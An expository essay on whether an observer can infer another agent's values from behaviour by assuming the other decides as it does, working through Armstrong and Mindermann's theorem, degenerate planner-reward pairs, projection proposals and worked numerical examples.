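# Whether inferring others' values from one's own case avoids normative assumptions or moves them

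## Why behaviour alone does not show what someone values

Preference inference is the task of working out what an agent values from what it does. Economists try to infer consumers' preferences from their purchases. In inverse reinforcement learning, computer scientists use programs to estimate a person's goals from their actions, so that a machine can serve those goals without anyone having to write them down. Both fields face the problem that people make mistakes. An observer who does not already know which actions are mistakes cannot tell the pursuit of one goal from a failure to reach another. One proposed solution is for the observer to assume that others decide as it does, and to infer their values on that basis. Whether this avoids judgements about what counts as a value, or only moves them somewhere less visible, depends first on how much behaviour leaves undetermined about an agent's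 values.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates the problem with a hand of poker. Alice and Bob are in the last round. Counting the shared cards on the table, Alice has three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

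Perhaps Alice wants money and, judging by the cards, expects to win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, judges by his manner that he holds the tens, and calls so that she can flatter him by losing a large pot. In this hand the two desires are exact opposites, since every chip she wins helps satisfy one at the expense of the other. Armstrong and Mindermann write the two Alices as two short programs, so her internal workings would differ, but she makes the same call in both cases.

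In *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Armstrong retells the example, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke, with different cards. Alice might want to win money or to lose it, and she might believe Bob's hand is worse or better than hers. If she wants money, she calls when she thinks she is ahead and folds when she thinks she is behind; if she wants to lose, she does the reverse. Her call therefore rules out two of the four combinations, but it doesn't rule out either desire or either belief, because she could want money and think she is ahead, or want to lose and think she is behind.

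Armstrong doubts that watching Alice for longer, or asking her, is sure to reveal what she wants. If she wants Bob, she might have played hard all evening because he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent, and people have strong motives to mislead about both sexual interest and poker strategy. In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong grants that the uncertainty "doesn't really persist" outside the narrow situation, and the original paper likewise notes in a footnote that one could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she then folded a winning hand, most people would conclude that she wanted to lose. But that conclusion assumes that someone who knows the cards acts sensibly on what she wants, which Alice's folding does not establish. According to the footnote, all such readings of other people already rest on a great many assumptions of this kind. The poker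 hand therefore shows only that one action can be ambiguous, and the claim that all of a person's behaviour together is ambiguous needs a separate argument.

### Policies, planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann make that argument using a few terms. A *policy* is a full description of what an agent does in every situation. A *reward function* formally represents what the agent values by assigning a number, between −1 and 1 in their version, to each action in each situation. A *planner* is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, false beliefs and biases. Alice's way of judging Bob's hand is part of her planner, while her wish for money or for Bob is part of her reward function. A *planner-reward pair* combines a planner p with a reward function R, and it fits a policy π if the planner produces exactly that policy from that reward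 function, written p(R) = π. A *values-rationality split* is the choice of one pair as the right one, which divides the agent's tendencies into what it values and how well it pursues what it values.

They then suppose that the observer knows the policy completely, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. Such an observer can already predict every action, so observing more behaviour would not resolve any remaining ambiguity.

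Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p produces π from R. To prove this, let p ignore its input and always output π, so that p(R) = π for every R. The theorem's second half is that any planner able to produce π produces it from some reward function, which is true by definition. Complete knowledge of behaviour therefore puts no restriction on the reward function and very little on the planner.

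The ambiguity in Theorem 1 goes further than one that specialists have long known about. Suppose the observer already knows how the agent plans, for example that it takes better actions more often than worse ones according to a fixed formula. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a whole family of reward functions still produces the same behaviour, however rich the data. But that family has a known shape, and experiments can shrink it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2021 proof that watching such an agent in two environments that work differently enough determines its rewards up to a constant. No comparable experiment removes the ambiguity in Theorem 1, because the policy already covers every situation and the planner is also unknown.

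### Four pairs that fit

A reader may suspect that common sense would exclude the planner in the proof, which looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann list three such *degenerate pairs* of planner and reward, which fit the behaviour perfectly but explain it entirely by the planner or entirely by the reward.

One explanation pairs the *indifferent planner* with a reward function that is zero everywhere. This planner outputs π whatever reward function it is given. On this account, the agent values nothing and acts only out of habit, so Alice calls because she usually calls in such situations.

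In another, the reward function holds all the content. The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation, and the reward function gives 1 to the action that the policy π prescribes and 0 to every other, so the planner reproduces π. On this account, Alice values calling here for its own sake and is perfectly rational about it, and every slip she has ever made counts as something she wanted.

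The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine it with the negative of the reward function just described, so the agent's actual action scores −1 and the alternatives score 0. The planner therefore again picks the action the agent actually takes. In Alice's case, this combination implies that she hates calling and always does what she hates most.

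The last manoeuvre works on any pair, including a plausible one. Let p be a plausible planner and R a plausible reward function, with p(R) = π. The negative planner, −p, flips the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then proceeds as p would. Given −R, it flips the sign back to R and outputs p(R), which is π. The *sign-flipped pair* (−p, −R) fits the behaviour exactly as well as the original pair, but attributes the opposite values to the agent. If the plausible account is that Alice wants money and plays fairly well, the flipped account is that she wants to be poor and is correspondingly bad at achieving that goal.

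Greedy pairs also arise in the standard model with a known planner. In that model, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the policy, used as a reward function, fits the behaviour as well as the true reward does. This reward only redescribes the agent's choices as her desires. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it the trivial estimator and notes that it differs from the true reward although it fits perfectly.

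Pooling evidence across tasks does not rule out sign-flipped pairs either. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) suppose that a person plans in the same way across many similar tasks, so that an observer can pool the evidence. If the person plans perfectly, the pooled evidence fits equally well with someone who has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible in every task. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer who drew that conclusion would infer a reward that is maximised by the worst possible behaviour.

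### The cost of a wrong choice

The ambiguity matters when an observer acts on what it infers. The resulting loss is called *regret*, the difference in value, by the true reward function, between the best available course of action and the one taken. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt a bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies agents that receive a distorted report of their true reward. On this analogy, an imperfect person's behaviour is a distorted report of what she values. If nothing limits the distortion, then whatever the observer does, there is some reward function consistent with the evidence under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any course of action could incur.

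The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 at each of ten steps, and the best conduct collects all ten points and the worst none. A course of action that earns eight points under one reward function earns two under its opposite, so its regret is two in the first case and eight in the second. The two regrets always add up to ten, so the observer can do no better than split them evenly, at five each, which is half the worst possible regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a separate theorem with the same fraction. Its example is an agent that does not know which of two states is the valuable one. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half the attainable value either way.

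This theorem covers only the worst case. It does not show that an observer who guesses will usually lose half of what was available, because that depends on how likely the bad reward functions are, and the theorem assigns them no probabilities. It is also not the paper's most original part. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the result and that extending it to preferences took little work. The reviewer advised emphasising the argument about simplicity instead.

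### Why simplicity does not decide

When many theories fit the same data, scientists commonly prefer the simplest. This preference, Occam's razor, seems to rule out the hypothesis that Alice hates everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object, and ask how the degenerate pairs rank.

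The degenerate pairs of planner and reward are nearly as simple as any pair that fits the policy can be. One short instruction, "apply this planner to this reward", turns any pair that fits into the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy also becomes a program for a degenerate pair with a few extra lines, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "give 1 to this and take the maximum". Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for Alice's policy is a million bits long and that each such instruction adds a hundred. Then every pair that fits needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need only a few hundred more than a million. The sign-flipped pair is longer or shorter than the original by only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity hardly separates what a person values from its exact opposite.

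Armstrong and Mindermann prove all of this, subject to a condition on the programming language. The length of the shortest program depends on the language, and one could design a language in which the sensible account of Alice is the single symbol 0 and every rival is enormously long. They exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which a handful of basic operations (applying a planner to a reward, flipping two signs, taking a maximum) have short programs. Which languages are reasonable in general is an old open problem. Even so, choosing a different language does not seem to make Occam's razor sufficient for inferring values, because someone who picked a language because it makes the sensible account of human values short would already have had to know which account was sensible.

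They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. They call their arguments mostly qualitative, since a formal definition of "reasonable", in the sense of agreeing with human judgements about rationality, would probably solve the whole problem. One argument is that a sensible pair must contain a great deal of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full planner would have to fix the size of that effect for each person and each product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Another argument is that the split depends on who is making it. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, people disagree about which answer to a standard puzzle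 of choice is rational, and the same person's report of her own values shifts with the order of the questions. Finally, philosophers and economists have searched for a simple recipe for a very long time without finding one.

These arguments are of unequal strength. The sensible pair is complicated, but so is the policy, and the first argument does not show that the pair is more complicated. If human behaviour comes from something like a set of values and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour might compute both, and the degenerate pairs, built on top of that program, would be slightly longer. The long history of failure is also consistent with this possibility, because a shortest program can be extremely hard to find. The argument from disagreement is stronger. If two cultures split the same policy in two ways, simplicity can favour at most one of them, and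 not necessarily one that anybody would endorse. The NIPS reviewer at first called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the score. The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the result about the sign-flipped pair does not depend on it.

Other measures of simplicity are not much better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs stay near the minimum when a program's running time is counted as well as its length, though two of the three require an added technical assumption. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three. But using the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest would give a balanced pair that is no more sensible. In his introduction to *Humans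 can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's plain-language version of the argument, Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every method that machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models. He takes it as suggestive that those methods would fail too.

### What has to come from elsewhere

If neither behaviour nor simplicity selects a pair of planner and reward function, some further assumption must. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about values or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The probability of some behaviour, given a reward function, is a sum over all possible planners, P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), so someone must supply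 P(p), the probability of each planner before any evidence comes in, to calculate it.

In practice, researchers who infer values from behaviour nearly always assume competence. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), on inferring the rewards of players in a game, still relies on some of them playing at least approximately optimally. This assumption rules out the sign-flipped pair, but it can also mislead. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes she is competent apart from random slips cannot tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Someone who does not know how people fail may draw stranger conclusions. In an example from a comment under *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*,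 an alien sees humans pass up profitable trades every day and infers that they do not want to be rich.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them, but they still had to assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some tasks. In tests on simulated agents navigating a grid, learning the planner gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network used to approximate the planner was inaccurate enough to outweigh this gain.

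A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests using obvious constraints to rule out reward functions. For example, if a man picks up a knife in his kitchen and makes a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, we can discard any reward function on which he wanted to stab himself. Armstrong agrees that any particular absurdity is easy to exclude, but objects that too many other candidates would remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one. Anyone who kept adding constraints until only good candidates remained would have specified human values by hand. The commenter replies that the harmful candidates would at least become a much smaller share of the total. Neither of them estimates how many constraints it would take, and the theorems do not provide a number. Both are still adding assumptions, since the sandwich is evidence of what the man wants only if we already believe that people generally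 avoid what they do not want.

Even describing values as preferences involves assumptions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that there are infinitely many possible comparisons between options, so anyone trying to learn a person's values must choose a few to ask about, and making that choice requires some theory of what values are.

Yet people routinely infer one another's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this. Their theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree about what someone wants must share *priors*, or starting assumptions, that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong has since looked to evolution for the source of these priors. The inference is sound, but agreement does not make a shared assumption correct. The same paper cites differences between cultures,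 and within a single person, as evidence that judgements of rationality are contingent. Human priors apparently overlap enough for people to understand each other, but vary too much for any one set to be taken as given.

"Others decide as I do" is a candidate for such a prior. It would fill the gap in the formula by specifying which planner the observer should expect before the other agent acts. Even complete observation of the other agent's behaviour cannot confirm it, because the behaviour fits equally well with planners quite unlike the observer's own. The assumption sounds like a factual claim about how another mind works, with no claim about what anyone ought to value. It remains open whether it is a factual assumption that is hard to check or a normative assumption stated as fact.

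## How an agent uses its own decision process to infer what others want

To infer someone's values from behaviour, an observer must already have some expectation about how that person decides, and it can base that expectation on how it decides itself. In the poker hand, Alice calls. The cards favour her, but Bob's confident manner suggests that he will win. An observer that judges hands by the cards, and then does whatever serves its aims, may assume that Alice decides the same way. It will then conclude that she believes she is ahead and called because she wants the money. An observer that judges hands by the opponent's manner, and makes the same assumption, will conclude that she believes she is behind and called because she wants to lose to Bob. Both observers reason correctly from the same call, but they reach opposite conclusions because they themselves decide differently.

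### The inference step by step

An observer o starts with an account of itself, a planner p_o and a reward function R_o that together produce its own policy, so that p_o(R_o) = π_o. It then observes another agent k's policy, π_k, and adds the *bridge assumption* that "others decide as I do", or p_k = p_o. Finally, it solves p_o(R) = π_k for R to find a reward function that its own planner would turn into k's behaviour. Applying the bridge assumption to a particular agent in this way is called *projection*. Solving for R does not use R_o, so an observer who loves money can still conclude that k does not.

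The observer also has to describe the situation from the other agent's position. To apply its planner to Alice, it must imagine holding her cards and sitting opposite Bob, and any mistake in doing so ends up in the reward function it attributes to her. *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint* (2026) models a mistake of this kind. One agent simulates another by running its own processes on labels that the two share, and it sees only the other's actions. In one example, a user and an AI assistant understand the word "serious" differently. For an ordinary revision, both meanings lead to similar edits, so the assistant sees no sign of the mismatch until it does something the user did not expect.

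The bridge assumption can also supply P(p), the prior over planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's formula. A *self-derived prior* is a P(p) that the agent takes from its own case. At the extreme, it gives the agent's own planner, p_o, probability 1, so the formula's sum over planners reduces to a single term. Any reward function that doesn't produce the observed policy under p_o is then ruled out.

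A more cautious observer puts most of the probability on its own planner and the rest on others. Suppose the observer who judges by the cards thinks there is a 90% chance that Alice does too and a 10% chance that she judges by Bob's manner. Before she acts, it also thinks she is equally likely to want Bob or money. Her call fits only two combinations: she goes by the cards and wants money (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45), or she goes by his manner and wants Bob (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). The probability that she wants money is therefore 0.45 out of 0.50, or 90%, the same as the observer's initial confidence that Alice decides as it does. More hands of the same kind would not change this figure, because every call is equally likely under both combinations. For the same reason, even complete knowledge of her policy would not change the odds between any planner-reward pair and its sign-flipped counterpart.

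### Bennett and Maruyama's proposal

Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describe a machine that interprets people's intentions through its own. They wanted a machine that could learn what most people in a population would consider ethical. They do not cite Armstrong and Mindermann and did not write the paper as an answer to them. The paper is a specification and reports no experiments.

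Bennett and Maruyama first distinguish an agent with intentions from a mimic. A mimic copies responses from a list of acceptable ones for particular situations, without knowing why any of them is on the list. An agent with intentions works out its response from a *concept*, which is a sentence that is true of exactly the acceptable pairs of situation and response. When the agent treats the concept as a goal, they call it the agent's intent. The agent learns the concept from examples by finding the most general statement that is both necessary and sufficient to account for them.

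The agent uses the same concept when it acts and when it watches someone else act. Bennett and Maruyama compare this to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a person grasps something and when they see someone else grasp it. The agent's memories are attached to its concepts, so observing another's behaviour brings back its own similar experiences. To explain someone's behaviour, the agent represents it as a response it might have made itself, and assumes that the other person "pursues similar overall goals". It then attributes to that person the reason it would have had for responding that way. If it sees someone suffering, for instance, it recalls its own suffering and infers that the person wants the suffering to stop. Bennett and Maruyama add that it will infer this only if its own compulsions would dictate the same wish.

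The proposal therefore requires the two agents to have similar compulsions and comparable past experiences. Otherwise they would form very different intents, and neither could correctly infer the other's. A machine has no human compulsions, so its designers must give it *objective functions* (scores to maximise) that approximate pleasure, pain, hunger and the like. Bennett and Maruyama concede that constructing these "seems a very difficult proposition". They suggest that a machine with different drives could still improve its objective functions by observing people's visible pain and pleasure. But it would need some way to tell pain from pleasure in people's reactions, which its own feelings were supposed to provide.

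Whether two agents have had comparable experiences is a factual question. The choice of objective functions is harder to classify because each function has two roles. It describes what the designers built the machine to maximise, which is a fact about the machine. But the machine also uses it as a model of people, and that model separates drives that count as wants from all other human tendencies. The designers chose how to separate them before the machine observed anyone.

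Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, gives a formal version of this inference. Suppose another agent's action causes the observer to do something it would not otherwise have done. The observer collects every goal that would explain the action, keeps those it would most prefer, and picks the least specific of these, meaning the one that the widest range of decisions would satisfy. Bennett describes this as asking what would make the observer act like the other agent "if places were exchanged".

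A passenger on a train takes the window seat that an observer was heading for. She might want to see the view, sit away from the aisle, or keep the observer out of the seat. If each goal would explain her move, an observer who cares most about views concludes that she wanted the view, and a spiteful observer concludes that she acted out of spite. Her behaviour narrows the list of goals, and the observer uses their own preferences to pick from the rest. In The Conversation's *Can machines be self-aware?*, Bennett describes a machine that uses its own preferences "as a baseline to predict what others may do".

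The 2023 version also assumes that both agents are "reasonably performant", meaning that their preferences strike a balance between what is rational and what natural selection will tolerate. This would exclude most accounts on which people reliably do the opposite of what they want, but only by assumption. Bennett cites Hume's point about "is" and "ought", and answers that feelings "are an ought from which one may derive all other oughts". The proposal thus starts from an explicit premise about value and uses the observer's own case to apply it to others.

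### Projecting a planner, a reward function or a split

Bennett and Maruyama's agent assumes that other people have goals similar to its own. That differs from assuming that they make decisions in a similar way, and the two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

An observer that projects its planner assumes that others decide the way it does, so if someone behaves differently in the same situation, it infers that she wants something different. An observer that projects its reward function assumes that others want what it wants. It sets R_k = R_o and solves p(R_o) = π_k for the planner, so it attributes every difference in behaviour to a difference in skill, belief or bias. If it wants money, it assumes that Alice does too, and nothing she does at the table could persuade it that she wants Bob. When she calls, it concludes that she went by the cards. If she had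 folded, it would have concluded that Bob's manner had fooled her.

If the observer projects both its planner and its reward function onto agent k, it has nothing left to infer. Then π_k = p_o(R_o) = π_o, so k does exactly what the observer would do in every situation. Any difference in their behaviour refutes this. Bennett and Maruyama avoid the problem by assuming only that goals are similar.

An observer can also project its values-rationality split, its way of sorting tendencies into values and errors. Suppose it sometimes buys sweets at the checkout on impulse, regards this as a mistake, and sees a woman buy far more of them. If it projects its planner, it assumes that she is as impulsive as it is, so she must buy more because she likes sweets more. If it projects only its split, it assumes that impulse buying is a mistake for her too, however often she does it, so she may buy more only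 because she is more impulsive.

The projected split is a rule about which of the woman's tendencies to count as values, so observing her cannot confirm it. Projecting the planner p_o also carries over the observer's split, although it looks more like an ordinary factual claim about how she decides. This is because p_o is what remains of the observer's behaviour once the observer has set aside what it values. If the observer had counted its own impulse buying as something it values, it would have projected a different planner.

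### What a shared planner rules out

An observer who assumes that others decide as it does makes two claims. The first, that everyone has the same planner, rules out almost nothing. The second is that this shared planner is the one the observer attributes to itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann count every function from reward functions to policies as a planner. So for any two different reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and any two policies, π₁ and π₂, some planner returns π₁ when given R₁ and π₂ when given R₂. The observer and Alice could therefore share a planner while the observer has R₁ and Alice has R₂, however each of them behaves. Sharing a planner excludes only the case where they have the same reward function but behave differently, because a function cannot return two outputs for one input. Adding more people hardly helps, because one can assign any reward functions to a thousand of them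 as long as any two who behave differently receive different ones.

Most of the degenerate pairs also remain possible. The indifferent planner is ruled out if people act differently, because it returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. If the observer would fold where Alice calls, no indifferent planner can account for both choices. But a similar planner remains possible, one that uses the reward function only as a label for looking up which policy to return.

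The greedy planner fits any number of people, because each person can be assigned a reward function that matches whatever she does. The anti-greedy planner fits just as well if the sign of every reward is flipped, which implies that everyone always does what she hates most. Sign-flipping also works for a whole population that shares a more plausible planner. If a planner p produces the observer's policy from R_o and Alice's from R_k, then −p produces the same two policies from −R_o and −R_k. Under this second explanation, both want the opposite of what they seem to want and are equally bad at getting it.

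Shah and colleagues ran into this problem in their tests on simulated agents, although they penalised complexity in the neural network that acted as the shared planner. They measured the reward earned by acting on the inferred values, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Learning the planner and the rewards together from scratch gave 2.6% on average, and alternating between the two gave −3.9%. When they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, the same two methods reached 86.4% and 85.0%.

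Yet the method that scored 2.6% was the best at predicting what the agents would do. For an agent that planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves on grids with new walls, compared with 63.6% for the same method after training on a perfect planner. It also scored 2.6% for all twelve types of simulated agent, which suggests that the rewards it inferred contained no information about what any of them wanted. The tests used only small artificial grids and one kind of network, so the percentages are weak evidence about inferring the values of real people. But they illustrate how a model with a shared planner can predict behaviour well and still get the values wrong.

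### Fixing the planner to the observer's own

The second claim, that the shared planner is the observer's own, narrows the possibilities much further. The observer now has a specific equation to solve, p_o(R) = π_k, and can discard every reward function R that its own planner p_o would not turn into the other agent's behaviour π_k. This rules out the sign-flipped account of Alice, unless the observer would behave the same way if it wanted the opposite. It also rules out the degenerate planners, unless the observer attributes one of them to itself.

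Another of Shah and colleagues' tests shows how much this helps when the planner is right. They gave the method an exact model of a perfect planner and had it infer the rewards of agents that planned perfectly. Acting on those inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum.

They also tried a method closer to projection. It learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used that planner to infer the rewards in another 1,000. The method earned 89.5% on average across all types of agent. But the known and unknown rewards belonged to the same simulated agent. A projecting observer learns the planner from its own case and applies it to someone else, and only the bridge assumption justifies that transfer.

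Fixing the planner also gives the bridge assumption some factual content, because observation can then count against it. Suppose the observer often eats at a restaurant that serves two dishes. When rested, it orders the dish it prefers, but when tired it orders the first on the menu regardless of preference. Two dishes and two states allow four possible policies, and this planner can produce only two of them, because its order when tired never changes. If another diner orders the second dish when she is tired, no reward function could make the observer's planner do the same. Either she does not decide as the observer does, or the observer has misdescribed its own planner.

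How much the assumption that others share the observer's planner limits what the observer can infer depends on the planner. The greedy planner can produce any policy, including all four in the restaurant. An observer who believes that it always does what it most wants will therefore conclude that all the people it watches are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, and no behaviour can prove it wrong.

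The indifferent planner is at the other extreme. It produces only one policy, so anyone who behaves differently refutes it, but if someone follows that policy, the observer learns nothing about what she wants. The observer in the restaurant falls in between. It can be wrong about another diner, and if her behaviour fits, it learns which dish she prefers when rested, but not when tired.

A diner who orders the first dish on the menu when tired may have stopped thinking about the menu, or she may want that dish more when she is tired. Both explanations predict the same choice, so a good fit to her choices does not confirm that she decides as the observer does.

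### A numerical example with noisy choices

People do not always make the same choice in the same situation, so models of choice usually include some randomness. In the formula that Shah and colleagues give, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. One can add a number β for how consistently the agent picks the better option. For a choice between tea and coffee, this gives

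P(tea) = e^(βR_tea) / (e^(βR_tea) + e^(βR_coffee)).

Rearranging gives β(R_tea − R_coffee) = ln(P(tea) / P(coffee)). If β is large, the agent nearly always takes the option it values more. If β is zero, it chooses at random, and if β is negative, it usually takes the option it values less.

If Dev takes tea 70% of the time, then Dev's consistency, β, times the difference in value between tea and coffee is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. An observer can learn only this product from Dev's choices, so to work out how much Dev prefers tea, the observer has to get β from somewhere else. Ann, Ben and Cleo each get it from their own case, calculating β from how often they take tea and how much they think they value it over coffee.

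| Observer | Takes tea | Values tea over coffee by | Consistency β | Infers that Dev values tea over coffee by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 88% | 1 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Ben | 62% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.69 |
| Cleo | 88% | −1 | −2 | −0.42 |

Ann and Ben agree that Dev prefers tea but disagree about how much. Ann takes tea more often than Dev does, and because she assumes that Dev is as consistent as she is, she infers that Dev cares less about tea than she does. Ben takes tea less often than Dev does, so by the same reasoning he infers that Dev cares more about it than he does. If only one cup of tea were left and it should go to whoever wants it most, Ann would keep it and Ben would give it to Dev.

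Dev's choices between tea and coffee cannot show that any of the three observers is wrong, because for any nonzero β, some difference in value produces exactly 70%. A third drink makes a test possible. If Dev also takes coffee over water 70% of the time, the two differences add up, and the formula predicts that Dev will take tea over water about 84% of the time. If Dev takes tea over water only half the time, the formula is wrong about Dev. The prediction is the same for every nonzero β, so this test can refute the formula the three observers share, but it can't show which of them has the right β.

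Cleo's inference is the most troubling. She takes tea exactly as often as Ann does, but she says she prefers coffee and usually picks the wrong drink. She assumes that Dev makes the same mistake, and concludes that Dev prefers coffee too. Her account of herself reverses both what Ann says she prefers and how reliably Ann says she chooses it, so it fits her behaviour as well as Ann's account fits Ann's. Ann and Cleo behave alike, watch the same person and apply the same bridge assumption, yet they would bring Dev different drinks. Nothing that Dev, Ann or Cleo does can show whether Ann or Cleo is right, so if Ann has better grounds, they must come from some knowledge of herself that her behaviour does not provide.

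## Whether an agent's own values are better determined than another's

Projection starts from the observer's account of itself, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the observer's own policy too. If Ann's values are better determined than Dev's, something other than her behaviour must determine them, and the obvious candidate is something inside her. Whether she can observe it is a separate problem, which arises only if it singles out one planner-reward pair.

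### Behaviour, code and labels

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers only the agent's policy. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm that leads from the agent's observations to its actions. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that identify which parts of the algorithm are the agent's beliefs, which are its preferences and which select actions. Someone with only white-box knowledge is like a programmer who can run a program line by line, but with every name in it replaced by random letters. She can see that module A calls module B, but not that A is supposed to represent the agent's preferences.

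Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, if only because we can always add steps that do nothing. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well for choosing among algorithms, but not for choosing how to label their parts. Suppose an agent's observations feed two modules, and both of these feed a third that selects actions. If we label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences" and then swap the labels, they still fit the connections between the modules. We can also redraw the boundaries so that the first two modules only pass information along and the third does all the processing. This gives us the indifferent planner again, even though we know the algorithm completely. This description is also simpler than the sensible one, which has to specify where each module ends.

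Better labels require some account of what beliefs and preferences are. Armstrong suggests, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, which would stop us from swapping the two labels in an agent that learns quickly. For people, he would add many specific rules, such as one that shouting and a red face indicate anger. Each rule narrows the choice of labels, but the person doing the labelling has to supply it.

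One commenter replied that simplicity might favour the sensible labels, because programs built from reusable parts are usually shorter than programs that repeat the same code, and marking the boundaries between parts adds little length. The commenter gave the example of a hockey match in which the teams switch ends for the second period. If a description separates what each team is trying to do from how it plays, only the first part has to change. Armstrong answered that the division that gives the shortest description is probably not the one that isolates preferences. He suspected that people find the second division natural because they already attribute wishes to one another, but he granted that the question was worth investigating empirically.

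The hockey example shows that separating goals from skill can shorten a description when the goals change and the skill does not. This is evidence against accounts that put everything into the planner or everything into the reward function, but not against a sign-flipped account, in which each team wants the puck in its own net and consistently plays against its own wishes. That account also needs only one change when the teams switch ends. Modular structure might therefore show where an agent's preferences are stored without showing whether the agent wants a given outcome or wants to avoid it.

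Another commenter asked whether an agent's preferences need to be part of its algorithm at all. The algorithm might contain only parameters a, b, c and d, and observers might work out the preferences from these using a function of their own. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, and of interpreting one another. If so, an agent that read all of its own code would have better information than most observers, but it would still need such a function to work out what it valued.

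### Two programs for Alice

Code can still distinguish agents that behaviour cannot. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong writes Alice's poker decision as a short program. One number, h₁, is her chance of winning if Bob's hand is random, given her cards and those on the table. Another, h₂, depends only on how Bob behaves. The program mixes the two in a proportion a:

P_win = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂.

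It calls if P_win is above 0.5 and otherwise folds. A second version is identical except that it calls if P_win is *below* 0.5. In the hand Alice actually holds, h₁ is high because her cards are good, and h₂ is low because Bob looks confident.

| | Goes by the cards (a = 1) | Goes by Bob's manner (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls if P_win is above 0.5 | Calls | Folds |
| Calls if P_win is below 0.5 | Folds | Calls |

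The two programs that call seem to be the two Alices of the original example, one who wants the money and one who wants Bob, and anyone who reads the code can tell them apart. This difference does not affect Theorem 1, which concerns only what a planner outputs, not how the agent computes it. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong accepts that looking directly at the models inside an agent means treating two algorithms differently even when they always give the same outputs.

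However, this reading of the code relies on the name "P_win". The meaning of h₁ is fairly clear, since it rises with the strength of Alice's hand. The code shows only that h₂ falls as Bob looks more confident. (The post says at one point that it rises, but the program works as described only if it falls.) Armstrong points out that Alice may regard Bob as a bluffer, in which case a low h₂ would mean that she expects to beat him. On that reading, the same code implies the opposite wishes. In the top right program of the table, Alice folds a hand that she expects to win, so she wants to lose. In the bottom right program, where she seemed to want Bob, she calls because she wants the money.

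Armstrong suggests two discoveries that would justify the original name. The program might correct h₂ in the right direction whenever Bob shows his cards, or h₂ might also take Alice's own cards into account and rise when they are better. His second example comes from Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to a word on the table. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin". Alice's program contains a map of Bob's word associations, on which the word nearest to "aquatic" is "New York", because the city is on the coast. Each time the program learns from a mistake, the map gets worse. The map alone is consistent with Alice trying to lose. But if it is part of a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, it is more plausible that she is trying to understand him and failing. Armstrong thinks that only a few interpretations will make sense once an algorithm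 is detailed enough and well enough connected to the world.

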